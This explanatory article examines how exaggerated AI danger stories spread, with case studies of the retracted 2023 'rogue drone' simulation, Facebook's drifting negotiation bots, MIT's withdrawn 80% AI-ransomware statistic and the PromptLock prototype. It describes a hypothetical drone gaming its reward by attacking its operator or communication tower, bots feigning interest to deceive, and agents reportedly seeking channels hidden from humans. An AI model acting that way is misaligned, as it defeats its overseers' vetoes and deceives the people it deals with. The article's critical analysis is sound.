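# Exaggerated and speculative news about AI dangers: how it spreads, why readers doubt it, and what it does to trust in AI research

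## What an exaggerated AI danger story is, and who tells it

An AI danger story is a public account of harm that an AI system has done, has tried to do or may soon do. Typical stories describe a system that attacked somebody, deceived its makers or escaped their control. Some are accurate. In others, the event never happened, the teller exaggerated a real finding, or only one company can examine the evidence. Readers usually cannot tell from a headline which kind a story is, and many doubt all of them equally. Many of the stories originate, directly or indirectly, in the work of a young and fairly small research field.

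### AI safety research

AI safety research is work to prevent harm from AI systems. Some of this harm comes from people who deliberately misuse a system, such as a fraudster who has a chatbot write scam messages. A system's own behaviour can also cause harm, even when nobody means any. For example, a model may invent dangerous medical advice or pursue a goal its developers never intended.

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a similarly broad definition, under which work on biased algorithms and privacy belongs to the field as fully as work on terrorism or runaway machines. They also show that people in the field often talk as if it covered only catastrophes from future systems. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed papers, found research on a broad range of risks across the whole life of a system, which counts against the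 common picture of a field preoccupied with human extinction. But the review left out preprints, technical reports and online forums, where much of the material behind danger stories first appears.

Some research on AI dangers is theoretical, such as lists of possible harms or arguments about how a more capable system might act. Some researchers test existing models. They measure whether a model can produce instructions for making a dangerous chemical, or they pose as malicious users and try to get past its safeguards, which is called red-teaming. Others work on prevention, for instance by filtering hazardous text out of the data a model learns from.

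Companies that build the models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, do part of this work. Universities have their own groups, such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and the British government runs the UK AI Security Institute. Independent evaluators, such as METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) and Palisade Research, test models they did not build. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) used a list of 35 labs and some individual researchers to collect the field's papers. People from these different groups often work together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) had writers from universities and nonprofits, a secretariat partly from the UK institute, and reviewers from most of the large AI companies.

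Universities publish more safety papers than companies do, but safety makes up a larger share of companies' papers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted 438 academic and 255 corporate papers on safety and reliability from January 2020 to March 2025, about 14% of the academic papers on generative AI in its sample and 20% of the corporate ones. The corporate papers concentrate on testing and on alignment, the effort to make a model act as people intend. A company that sells a model therefore often produces much of the test evidence about that model's dangers, and critics of its warnings usually point this out.

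Few people work on safety inside AI companies. The columnist Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, guessed that they might all fit on a single transatlantic flight. If that rough estimate is close, only a few hundred people have the inside knowledge needed to check a surprising claim quickly.

### How findings reach the public

Researchers publish papers, often as preprints that no journal has reviewed. Developers usually release a new model with a system card, which describes the model's tests and risks. Companies also issue threat reports about criminals and spies they have caught using their products. These reports are most useful to outsiders when they include indicators of compromise, which are technical traces of an intrusion, such as network addresses and file signatures. Other organisations can use these traces to search their own records for the same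 intruder and check the company's account. Press releases, conference talks and social media posts spread the findings, usually in fewer words.

Much of this material is easy to misread. A capability claim is a statement about what an AI system can do or has done, and a headline writer can change "can" to "has" without noticing. A proof of concept is a working demonstration that researchers build to show that something is possible, not to use against real targets. A test scenario is an artificial situation that researchers build to see how a model behaves. The model's responses are real even if the people and stakes are invented.

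Journalists choose what to report from all this, and they don't usually focus on danger. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, a 2024 survey of research on AI journalism, Nielsen found that coverage tends to be positive and to follow the industry's lead. In a 2018 Reuters Institute study of British coverage, nearly 60% of articles were prompted by an industry product, initiative or announcement. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice the share from academia. Most of this research predates the boom in generative AI, and early work on British headlines since then describes a swing between promised solutions and imminent peril. Nielsen worries most that journalists take claims about what the technology can do at face value, a habit that can distort frightening stories as easily as flattering ones.

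Exaggeration can also begin long before a reporter is involved. *Understanding the Problem of "Hype"* (Intemann, 2022) cites studies that found it in grant applications, conference presentations, journal articles and university press releases.

### Six kinds of story

Danger stories go wrong in different ways, and some do not go wrong at all but remain unproven. Six kinds recur.

- An event that never happened: the teller recounts an incident that did not take place, as in the 2023 story of a drone that killed its operator.
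- A statistic the data do not support: a number circulates that its own study cannot yield, as in a 2025 claim about AI and ransomware, the malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.
- A proof of concept taken for an attack: a laboratory demonstration passes for a criminal's weapon, as in a second ransomware claim from 2025.
- A test scenario told as an incident: the model did roughly what the headline describes, but in a situation that researchers had made up, as in the 2025 blackmail test of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.
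- A real event reported with too little evidence to check: outsiders have to take the details on trust, as in Anthropic's 2025 report of an AI-run spying campaign.
- A forecast: the harm lies in the future, as in the extinction warnings of September 2026, which belong with the case of Jacob Coxon's resignation.

One story can combine several of these. When OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 in 2019, and when Anthropic held back Claude Mythos in 2026, each company made a claim about what its model could do and a forecast of what people would do with it. Outsiders can test the claim once they have the model, but delaying or restricting the release for safety makes the forecast harder to check.

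### Exaggerated and speculative

A story is exaggerated when its teller claims more than the source supports, which anyone with access to the source can check by comparing the two. A story can be exaggerated even if every sentence in it is true. Intemann describes a 1995 news story, based on an American Heart Association press release, that calcium channel blockers, a common treatment for high blood pressure, might raise the risk of a heart attack by 60%. The reporters stated the findings correctly but left out that the risk was mainly to patients who already had heart disease, and that the studies covered only short-acting versions of the drugs at higher than normal doses. Some patients were frightened and stopped taking their medication.

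A speculative claim concerns something that has not happened or that nobody can yet observe, so there is no record to check it against. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. They argue that people can only judge how plausible such futures are, not prove or disprove them. This holds for open-ended warnings but seems slightly too strong for forecasts that name a definite event and a date. Such a forecast is disproved if the date passes without the event, and researchers can already test some of its premises because they concern present systems.

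Bareis and colleagues are critical of much of what they read, and they take up the philosopher Alfred Nordmann's warning about "if and then" reasoning. A writer starts by saying that if machines learn to improve themselves, then people may lose control of them. The writer then discusses the loss of control, its consequences and the measures it would call for. By the end, the writer treats the loss of control as already on its way, although nobody has argued for the "if". The speculative claim is now exaggerated, and a reader can catch the change by going back to the first page.

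A forecaster who makes clear that a prediction is conditional may be sincere and reason carefully, yet still have proved nothing. Forecasts also vary in quality. *How media hype affects our physics teaching* (2023), an article on quantum computing, places claims about a new technology on a scale from uncertain but well-founded prediction, through conjecture, to absurdity. Predictions about AI range across the same scale.

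How much evidence a warning needs depends partly on how much harm a mistake would do. In 1998 the biologist Patricia Hunt noticed damaged eggs in mice that should have been healthy. She traced the damage to BPA, a chemical that had leached from their plastic cages and water bottles after they were washed with the wrong detergent. Manufacturers also used BPA in baby bottles. Hunt warned the public based on very limited data, and the industry called her an alarmist. Intemann argues that this charge fails if one thinks even weak evidence of harm to infants is reason enough to speak up. Governments face the same choice with AI, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". If governments act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. High stakes can justify an early warning, but they don't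 justify overstating the evidence.

### Hype, criti-hype and false alarm

Hype is a claim about benefits or dangers that makes its audience more confident than the evidence warrants. Generalising beyond the data is not enough to make a claim hype, because scientists do that all the time.

Not everyone uses "hype" this widely. Intemann uses it only for exaggerated benefits and calls exaggerated danger "alarmism". Bareis (2026), in *Ask Me Anything*, a study of the excitement around ChatGPT, treats hype as a social process that a few prominent people start and an audience must pass on, and that draws on fear as well as hope. Duarte (2024), in *As the AI Bubble Deflates*, focuses mainly on misrepresentation of what AI systems can do. Using one word for exaggerated promises and dangers is practical because both can involve the same error. If a system can break into only a few badly defended networks,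 someone who announces that it can break into any network makes the same error whether they are selling the system or warning about it.

Describing what a machine does in human terms can make this error more likely. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) argues that such language helps create the misperceptions on which hype depends. Verbs like "scheme" and "want" may be convenient shorthand among researchers who know what they measured, but newspaper readers don't have that information.

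Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts and repeats inflated claims about a technology's power. For example, a critic might accept a company's claim that its product will transform everything, but present this as frightening rather than exciting. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applied the term to talk of AI doom, though others dispute this use.

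A false alarm is a warning of something that did not happen by the time predicted. A warning of disaster by 2025 was a false alarm if no disaster happened by then, but a warning of disaster by 2035 can't be called a false alarm in 2026, however improbable it sounds. The label is harder to apply when people heed the warning, because a harm that precautions prevented can look afterwards just like a harm that was never coming.

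### Danger, speaker and research

People who argue about AI warnings often don't distinguish between believing that a danger is real, trusting the person who warns of it, and trusting the research behind the warning, even though any of these can increase while another decreases.

Trust in a speaker depends on source credibility, which is how competent and honest an audience judges the person or organization making a claim to be. These two judgments can differ, as when a reader regards a company's researchers as the best in the world but still suspects that the company wants to advertise its product.

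The case of Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, shows that a speaker's character may be weak evidence about the danger. In 2023, New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* named him as one of the most prominent people warning of an AI apocalypse, and said he might sincerely believe in it. Later that year a jury convicted him of fraud. The conviction gave anyone who had relied on his word good reason to stop, but it did not change the results of any experiment on an AI system.

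Belief in a danger can also grow without researchers. Somebody who has watched a chatbot mislead a relative may fear AI more and trust the people who build and study it less. Another reader may find a forecaster honest and well informed but think the forecast is wrong. Trust in the research itself can suffer when a press release exaggerates a careful experiment and readers who notice blame the experiment. Intemann adds that hype can reduce trust in scientists even among people who never believed the hype.

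*Talking existential risk into being* applies three tests from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas to the argument that AI could cause human extinction. The tests are whether a claim is true, whether the speaker means it, and whether it is right to make it in that setting. A speaker's sincerity does not determine whether the claim is true.

Experimental evidence also supports treating the attitudes separately. For *The hype effect*, researchers showed each of 622 people in the United States one of ten video news segments about AI, which varied in how much hype they contained and whether the outcomes were good or bad. The amount of hype had little direct effect on how credible viewers found the scientists. Viewers' ratings of journalists and news sources depended more on their existing attitudes to AI, their emotions and where the segment came from. More anxious viewers rated scientists,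 journalists and news sources as less credible. The researchers measured anxiety after the videos and did not assign it at random, so it is unclear whether fear made people distrustful or wary people were more easily frightened.

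## The drone said to have killed its operator (2023)

In May 2023 a US Air Force colonel told an audience in London that an AI-controlled drone had killed its own operator in a simulation. Within ten days he retracted the claim, saying that nobody had run the simulation, but news outlets around the world had already reported it.

### From the talk to the headlines

The Royal Aeronautical Society held its Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit on 23 and 24 May, with nearly 70 speakers. One was Colonel Tucker Hamilton, a test pilot and the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. On 26 May the society published a long account of the event by two of its editors, Robinson and Bridgewater. *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* included a few paragraphs on Hamilton near the end. In the heading, the editors asked whether Skynet, the murderous military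 computer of the Terminator films, was already here.

Robinson and Bridgewater wrote that in "one simulated test" a drone was assigned to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, while a human operator made the final decision on each strike. According to their account, training had rewarded the drone for destroying sites, so it attacked the operator, whose refusals prevented strikes. They then quoted Hamilton as saying, "We were training it in simulation". He said that after the trainers took away points for killing the operator, the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders. He concluded that nobody should talk about autonomous machines without talking about ethics.

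The false part of the story was therefore in the original write-up, in the speaker's own words. A reader who distrusted the headlines and checked the write-up would have found the same simulation described there.

The write-up attracted little notice for five days. According to Sandboxx's *How a false story about the Air Force’s ‘rogue’ AI*, social media accounts began posting screenshots of it on 31 May, many with captions that left out the simulation. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) reproduces one such tweet. Its text describes the Air Force training a drone that then "started attacking the human operators", and only the attached screenshot mentions a simulation.

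News outlets picked up the story on Thursday 1 June. Vice ran the headline "AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test". A Channel 4 fact check the next day listed similar headlines from Insider and Fox News. Some outlets were more careful, and the Irish Times (2023) told readers that no real person had been harmed. But even the careful reports assumed that the simulation had taken place. The Royal Aeronautical Society also described it as a "simulated test" before Hamilton's correction.

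### The denial and the correction

The Air Force quickly denied the story. Its spokesperson, Ann Stefanek, told Insider that the service "has not conducted any such AI-drone simulations" and that the colonel's remarks seemed to have been anecdotal and "taken out of context". On 2 June the society added a notice to its write-up. Hamilton now said that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. He added that the Air Force had not tested any armed AI in this way, in reality or in simulation.

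The correction came seven days after the write-up, two days after the screenshots began to spread and about one day after the main headlines. According to Vice's own log, its editors put quotation marks around "Kills" in the headline at 8:37 p.m. on 1 June. They changed the headline again just before 1 a.m., after the Air Force's denial, and once more at 7:30 a.m., after Hamilton's statement.

The two official explanations do not fit together well. If Hamilton's remarks were "taken out of context", the fault lies with whoever reported the talk, but it is hard to think of a context in which "we were training it in simulation" would not describe training that took place. Hamilton's own explanation, that he misspoke, fits the quotation better.

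The only person who vouched for the simulation has withdrawn his account, and no document or second witness has turned up to support it. Channel 4 found strong evidence against the event and none for it. Tuquero (2023) rated the claim false in *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation*, a fact check for PolitiFact. Channel 4 and Full Fact both acknowledged that outsiders cannot inspect every simulation the US military has run, and an air force has obvious reasons to deny a story like this. Full Fact could not establish who came up with the thought experiment.

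Several specialists had doubted the story before the correction. A BBC reporter spent a morning calling experts in defence and AI and found all of them very sceptical (*US Air Force denies AI drone attacked operator in test*). In DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga* (2023), Paul Scharre, who writes about military AI at the Center for a New American Security, recalled first wanting to ask what had actually happened. He knew of many learning systems that had done surprising things. In his experience, they had rarely understood their situation and turned on their controllers, and had more often taken their instructions literally or found a loophole in their scoring.

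### How a score can reward the wrong thing

Programs trained by reinforcement learning do exploit loopholes. Such a program tries many actions, receives points for some of them and gradually does more of whatever earns points. The points are meant to reflect what the designers want, but designers easily leave something out. Scharre's favourite example is a program that learned to play Tetris, the game of stacking falling blocks. It did not play very well, but it learned to pause the game just before the last block fell, so that it never lost. Researchers use the terms reward hacking and specification gaming for cases where a program scores well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score.

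An invented example shows how the same thing could happen with Hamilton's drone. Suppose the drone carries ten missiles and finds ten missile sites. The operator would approve six strikes and veto four. The drone fires unless it receives a veto, and destroying either the operator or the communication tower uses one missile. The table gives the drone's total score under three different scoring rules.

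| What the drone does | 10 points for every site destroyed | The same, minus 100 for killing the operator | 10 points for approved sites only, minus 100 for killing the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the operator | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Kills the operator, then strikes nine sites | 90 | −10 | −100 |
| Destroys the tower, then strikes nine sites | 90 | 90 | 0 |

Under the simplest rule, the drone scores 30 points less if it obeys the operator. The designers never told it to attack anyone, but they attached no value to the operator's life or to the veto. Adding a penalty for killing the operator still leaves the veto without value, so the tower becomes the best target, as in the second half of Hamilton's story. The third rule gives points only for strikes the operator has approved, so the drone does best by obeying. Even that rule has a gap, because a drone could score 100 by tricking the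 operator into approving all ten sites.

A program that had merely happened on the higher total during training would behave in the same way as the drone, without anger or a wish for freedom. The verbs in the original story suggest otherwise. Hamilton spoke of a system that "started realising" things, and Robinson and Bridgewater wrote that it "decided".

The scenario depends heavily, though, on the assumption that the drone may fire without an answer from the operator. If its weapons stayed locked until the operator approved a strike, killing the operator would prevent the drone from striking anything. Engineers can also put a safeguard outside the scoring. Steve Wright, a professor of aerospace engineering at the University of the West of England, told the BBC that aircraft designers always add a second, conventionally programmed computer that can cut off the first if it behaves strangely.

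Another reason to doubt that a training run would have gone as Hamilton described is how simulations are built. A program can learn to attack its operator in a simulation only if a programmer has included the operator as something a missile can hit, and has made the vetoes stop when that happens. The same is true of the tower. Somebody might build this on purpose to see what happens, but then the attack would not be much of a surprise. The BBC reported that some people on social media made a related point at the time, saying that any experiment was more likely to have been a planned scenario than a drone learning as it went.

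### What a thought experiment can show

Hamilton's thought experiment shows that a score which counts only destroyed targets can favour removing the person who holds the veto, and that penalising one way of doing so may just shift the problem. This follows from the assumptions and can be checked without flying a drone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar point in 2003 with an imaginary AI that is told only to make as many paperclips as possible and removes anyone who gets in its way. Vice compared the two stories, but Bostrom's readers know that his is imaginary.

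In his correction, Hamilton said that the Air Force had never run the experiment and did not need to run it to see that the drone's attack was "a plausible outcome". Whether it is plausible depends on whether engineers would write such a crude score, whether the drone would find the loophole in training, and whether testers would miss it. Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, disagreed with Hamilton. He told DefenseScoop that some people had responded to the retraction by saying that the attack could have happened anyway. He thought it could not, at least not as described, because the Pentagon's review process for autonomous weapons would have caught the problem. The thought experiment cannot settle this disagreement because it contains no information about how well the reviews work.

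Shanahan nevertheless thought such exercises were useful, because they give planners ideas about how to prevent the outcome. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official who had helped revise the rules on autonomous weapons, told DefenseScoop that the episode should increase confidence in the department. That seems generous. A senior test officer's concern about badly designed scores is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the department has solved the problem. To learn whether a particular system would behave like the drone, researchers have to build the situation and run it, as Anthropic did with its blackmail test in 2025.

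### The Facebook bots that invented a language (2017)

Six years earlier, a real experiment had led to a similar story. In *Deal or No Deal* (2017), Lewis and colleagues at Facebook's AI laboratory trained bots to negotiate in English. Two bots had to divide a few books, hats and balls, and each bot had its own values for the items. The researchers collected a large set of negotiations between people and trained the bots to imitate them. They then used reinforcement learning to make the bots pursue better deals, which greatly improved their bargaining.

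The bots were scored on the deal they reached, not on their English. When both learned at the same time, each could adjust to the other's odd phrasing, and nothing kept their sentences close to what a person would say. One bot wrote "balls have zero to me" and then repeated "to me" over and over. To prevent this, the researchers let only one bot learn and kept its partner fixed as a model of human speech. The paper treats the drift as a minor technical problem, and its conclusion lists more varied wording "without diverging from human language" as future work.

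This happened because the designers had left something they wanted out of the score, a small and harmless version of the drone's problem. The paper also describes bots that feigned interest in an item they did not value so they could later concede it. For anyone worried about deceptive machines, this was arguably more interesting than the broken English.

Early coverage was odd but broadly accurate. The World Economic Forum's *A Facebook chatbot recently created its own non-human language* (2017) explained in June that the researchers had adjusted their model because the bots were drifting away from human language. A later article in Co.Design printed the garbled conversation between "Bob" and "Alice" and reported that Facebook had decided to require plain English. The story changed around the end of July. The Logical Indian's *Did Facebook Shut Down A “Creepy AI” For Inventing Its Own Language?*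 (2017) collected headlines claiming that Facebook's engineers had panicked and pulled the plug. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots* (2017), which set out to debunk the story, noted that an Australian television channel had called it an "artificial intelligence emergency".

The Indian fact-checkers at BOOM asked Mark Wilson, who wrote the Co.Design article, what had happened. He understood that Facebook had reprogrammed the bots to speak English. Changing a program may require stopping it for a while, so "shut down" is perhaps not wholly false, but the motive was invented. The researchers wanted bots that could talk to people, and these had become useless for that purpose.

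### The stories in 2025 and 2026

The Facebook story is still in circulation, often in a form that is partly accurate and partly alarmist. In September 2026 the Spanish news site Qué! published *Bob y Alice* (2026). The full headline describes it as the true story of the two AIs that Meta (formerly Facebook) "switched off" for speaking in their own code, and adds that they endanger humanity today. The quotation marks around "switched off" hint at doubt, and the article opens by conceding that the bots did nothing extraordinary, but people who see only the headline will probably get the 2017 version.

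Eleven days earlier, in the New Indian Express opinion piece *What Big Tech refused to learn from Bob and Alice*, Tewari (2026) had treated the bots as an early warning that AI companies ignored. The bots did stop using ordinary English. The example works well enough as a warning about badly chosen scores, but it is weak evidence that machines were slipping out of control, since the researchers noticed the problem and fixed it.

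News accounts also retell the old story about new events. In February 2026 some suggested that AI agents on Moltbook, a social media platform for such agents, had asked for an encrypted channel where humans could not observe them. Kahn (2026) reported the comparison with Bob and Alice in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, but noted that Moltbook might be risky for other reasons. In September Euronews covered a different study in *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026). The new study could be right even though similar headlines in 2017 were wrong.

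The correction to the drone story seems to have worked better. Weeks afterward, Sandboxx found that people were still posting the story as fact on Twitter, TikTok and YouTube, but clear examples from 2025 or 2026 are hard to find. When Stratton and Kehrt retold the story for The War Horse, a news site about the military, they included the Air Force's denial and Hamilton's statement that nobody had run the experiment.

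## Two claims about AI ransomware (2025)

AI could help a ransomware gang at almost every step, from writing the email that tricks an employee to judging how much the victim can afford. A report that gangs are using it therefore sounds plausible before anyone checks the evidence. Two such reports spread in 2025. One was a statistic in a working paper, which is a study that researchers circulate before peer review. The other was about a single program that a security company had found.

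### Counting to 80%

On 10 April 2025, Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, a research centre at MIT's business school, issued a working paper with Safe Security, a company that sells AI software for assessing cyber risk. Two of the four authors belonged to the centre and two to the company. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) reported that 80.83% of recorded ransomware events in 2024 "were attributed to threat actors utilizing AI". A threat actor is a person or group that carries out attacks. The subtitle and summary make the stronger claim that the attacks themselves are "AI-Driven" and that AI "drives" 80% of them.

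The more cautious wording describes what the researchers counted. They labelled eight criminal groups as AI-enabled and then counted every attack by those groups.

| Group | Attacks | Source cited for the group |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | US government advisory |
| RansomHub | 548 | US government advisory |
| Akira | 314 | Article predicting AI-driven attacks in 2025 |
| ALPHV/BlackCat | 189 | US government advisory |
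| BlackBasta | 155 | US government advisory |
| Cactus | 93 | Security company's account of one infection |
| DragonForce | 84 | Security company's page on an attack on one firm |
| FunkSec | 74 | Security company's report on an "AI-powered" group |
| Total | 2,272 | |

The total is 80.83% of the 2,811 incidents that Siegel and colleagues say they recorded. But the label applies to the whole group, and nobody checked whether any particular attack involved AI. If one member of LockBit had once asked a chatbot to tidy up the English in a ransom note, all 815 LockBit attacks would count towards the 80%. Some of these groups also rent their software to other criminals, who pick the victims and break in themselves, so the developers' use of AI is even weaker evidence that a given attack involved it.

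One table also swaps two figures from the text beside it, which gives 155 attacks for ALPHV and 189 for BlackBasta. A year-by-year table later in the paper agrees with the text. The error doesn't affect the total, but a reviewer would probably have caught it.

The labels have weak support. Those for four of the groups, which account for 1,707 attacks, rest on advisories from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Gooding (2025) reports in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* that none of the CISA advisories the paper cites mentions AI. Without those four groups, 565 attacks remain, or 20%. These still include Akira's attacks, but the headline of the source for Akira describes a group "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", a forecast that can't show Akira used AI in 2024. Counting only FunkSec leaves 74 attacks,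 or 2.6%. Elsewhere in the paper, Siegel and colleagues list 29 groups that they say use AI, including these eight. They cite a Microsoft blog post and a public list on GitHub but don't match sources to groups.

None of these percentages is a good estimate of how much ransomware involves AI. They show how much the result changes when a few labels are changed.

The 2,811 figure appears to cover only one year's attacks by ten groups, though Siegel and colleagues present it as the number of ransomware attacks recorded in 2023 and 2024. The critics seem to have missed this. The paper's year-by-year table lists only ten groups, under the heading "Top 10 AI Associated Ransomware Threat Actors", and its 2024 column adds up to exactly 2,811. The 539 attacks counted as "non-AI" all come from two of the ten, Play with 340 and Medusa with 199. If this reading is right, the 80% is the other eight groups'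 share of attacks by ten groups that the researchers had picked for their association with AI. Going by the table's heading, all the attacks should have counted as AI-associated, which would make the share 100%.

### From "utilizing AI" to "powered by AI"

MIT did much of the simplifying before any journalist did. Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *Newsletter #59*, for the second quarter of 2025, said that the researchers "were able to determine" that 80% of ransomware attacks "are now powered by AI". The business school's website then ran an article by Zach Church, its editorial director. Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*, an extract from a report in The Register, gives the article's original title as "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence". A blogger's repost of the article on Notaspampeanas, *MIT researchers found 80% of ransomware attacks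 now use artificial intelligence*, also contains the phrase "powered by artificial intelligence".

Trade publications then repeated the claim. On 11 September, *MIT Sloan*, Çelebi's (2025) article for the technology site Dataconomy, reported that 80% of attacks "now rely on AI". The same day, Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, told SecureWorld readers that the statistic "isn't theoretical" and rested on comprehensive data. Sivesind attributed 189 attacks to ALPHV, the figure from the table with the slip, and quoted no one outside the research team. TechRadar's *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI* reversed the statistic, which made conventional attacks seem like a leftover minority.

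By this point the sentence no longer mentioned the groups. Readers of the original wording might at least have asked what "utilizing AI" meant and how the researchers knew. "Powered by AI" prompts neither question, because it implies that somebody had examined the attack. Later retellings also widened the claim. The title of Yeo & Yeo's *80% of Malware Is Powered by AI*, a post on a company blog, extends the figure from ransomware to all malware, and the post opens by claiming that human hackers no longer drive most cyberattacks.

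Still, the journalists added less exaggeration than one might expect. Sivesind wrote that attackers no longer rely on "manual orchestration", which is absurd because criminal gangs employ plenty of people. But Siegel and colleagues had already written that AI was "now automating entire attack sequences", so the exaggeration was in the original, as it was with the colonel's drone.

### The objections

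In late October, more than six months after the paper came out, Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who monitors ransomware groups, attacked it on Mastodon. He called it "absolutely ridiculous" and said it relabelled ordinary criminal operations as AI without evidence. One of his examples was REvil, a gang that Siegel and colleagues said used AI to set its ransom demands according to each victim's finances. Beaumont said that none of the cited sources had reported this, and that REvil was operating before the boom in generative AI.

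Several of the paper's other examples have the same weakness. Siegel and colleagues took it as a sign of AI that the Clop gang targets valuable documents and skips system files, and that LockBit's software often strikes at night or on holidays. Neither requires AI, since a criminal can do both with a list of file types and a calendar. They wrote that Emotet and Ryuk, two older malicious programs, spread using "AI-like features", which comes close to conceding that the programs didn't use AI. They even described WannaCry, a program that spread to computers around the world in 2017, as an AI-powered attack.

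Marcus Hutchins, the researcher known for stopping WannaCry, also criticized the paper on LinkedIn. He wrote that its test for "using AI" amounted to using it "for anything in any capacity", and that its authors never explained how they had established even that. He had tracked many of the named groups for his job and said they did not use AI. He added that several of the groups had disappeared before 2023, one of them before the first GPT model came out.

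The missing explanation is a much stronger objection than the other two. Anyone who says that a group uses AI needs some observation to support it, and Siegel and colleagues offered none for most of the 2,272 attacks. Including defunct gangs is embarrassing, but they appear only among the paper's examples and account for none of those attacks, so removing them would not change the percentage. Hutchins's testimony carries weight because few people know these groups better, but no outsider can see everything a criminal types into a chatbot.

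Gooding also compared the paper with two large surveys of attacks from 2025. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, described criminals using AI to clone voices, sort stolen data and produce phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords. It treated malicious programs containing AI as laboratory demonstrations. The American telecoms company Verizon found ransomware in 44% of confirmed breaches, and the intruders had mostly got in with stolen credentials or through known flaws. Neither finding proves that AI was absent, since a chatbot may have written the email that captured a password. But professional investigators had examined a great many break-ins without noticing AI in anything like 80% of them. Beaumont said he had never seen an AI ransomware incident, and dozens of other professionals replied that they hadn't either.

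He calls this kind of material "cyberslop", meaning baseless claims about AI threats from trusted institutions that stand to profit from them. The business connections were real, though their importance is debatable. Companies pay to belong to the MIT centre, and Safe Security sells the sort of AI-based risk management that the paper recommends. Gooding noticed that the references include the company's own marketing. Techzine also reported an allegation that two MIT professors sat on the board of Safe Security, which was funding the collaboration. Beaumont had first described it as a technical advisory board, which usually has no control over a company. These connections were a good reason to examine the number closely, but they don't show that it is wrong. A reader who knew nothing about them could have found that out by checking the footnotes and doing some arithmetic.

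### The withdrawal

MIT Sloan had taken the paper offline by 31 October, within days of Beaumont's posts. According to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025), a note in its place said the paper was "being updated based on some recent reviews". The school also removed the statistic from Church's article and retitled it *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*. Church still warns in the article that criminals regularly use AI, and an editor's note mentions "a working paper that is being updated" without saying what was wrong with it.

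Siegel, who directs the centre, promised a new version as fast as possible. He said the paper's main points were that the use of AI in ransomware is increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies can already prepare. This position is sensible, but readers could not have taken it from a paper whose subtitle gave a figure of 80% for something researchers still needed a way to measure.

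The new version has not turned up. A copy of Church's article saved in May 2026 still had the editor's note saying that the update was under way. Neither Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *Newsletter #61* (2025), which covers the quarter of the withdrawal, nor its *Newsletter #63* (2026) mentions the withdrawal or a revised paper.

### PromptLock

The second claim came from ESET, a Slovak antivirus company. In late August 2025 its researchers announced that they had discovered "the first known AI-powered ransomware", which they named PromptLock. They had found it on VirusTotal, a website where anybody can upload a suspicious file and have many companies' scanners examine it. Finding a program there doesn't show that anyone attacked a victim with it.

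ESET (2025) was fairly open about this. In the second paragraph of its announcement, the company said it had not seen PromptLock in actual attacks and thought it was a proof of concept or a work in progress. The researchers also noted that one destructive function seemed unfinished. But the first sentence contained none of these reservations, so an editor could write a headline from it without reading them. The rest of the text described AI tools that could "supercharge" ransomware and attacks at "a speed and scale once thought impossible".

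A team at New York University's engineering school, including the doctoral candidate Md Raz, built PromptLock to find out whether a language model could carry out a ransomware attack from beginning to end. The researchers uploaded it to VirusTotal themselves. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* says that ESET learned where PromptLock came from two days after its announcement. ESET's public update, dated 3 September, is at the top of the original announcement page.

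ESET conceded very little in the update. It wrote that academic researchers had contacted it, that the prototype in their study "closely resembles" the samples, and that this supported its belief that PromptLock was a proof of concept. It maintained that its findings "remain valid" because the samples were still the first known case of AI-powered ransomware.

Whether that is right depends on what counts as ransomware. If the word covers any program designed to lock files and demand payment, ESET's claim can stand, as far as anybody knows. But most people take a "case" of ransomware to involve a criminal and a victim, and PromptLock had neither. According to NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware*, the program will not run outside a laboratory. ESET did not know that in August, and the phrase "work in progress" left open the possibility that a criminal was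 still building it. The company had since learned something important, and its update would have been better if it had said so.

Some corrections overstated what ESET had claimed, because the people writing them didn't know about its caveat. Slashdot's *First AI-Powered 'Self-Composing' Ransomware Was Actually Just a University Research Project*, a summary of a Tom's Hardware story, reported that ESET thought it had found the program "in the wild", meaning in use by real attackers. NYU's account says that security analysts mistook the prototype for real malware. That may be true of some analysts, but ESET had written in its second paragraph that it had not seen the program used in attacks.

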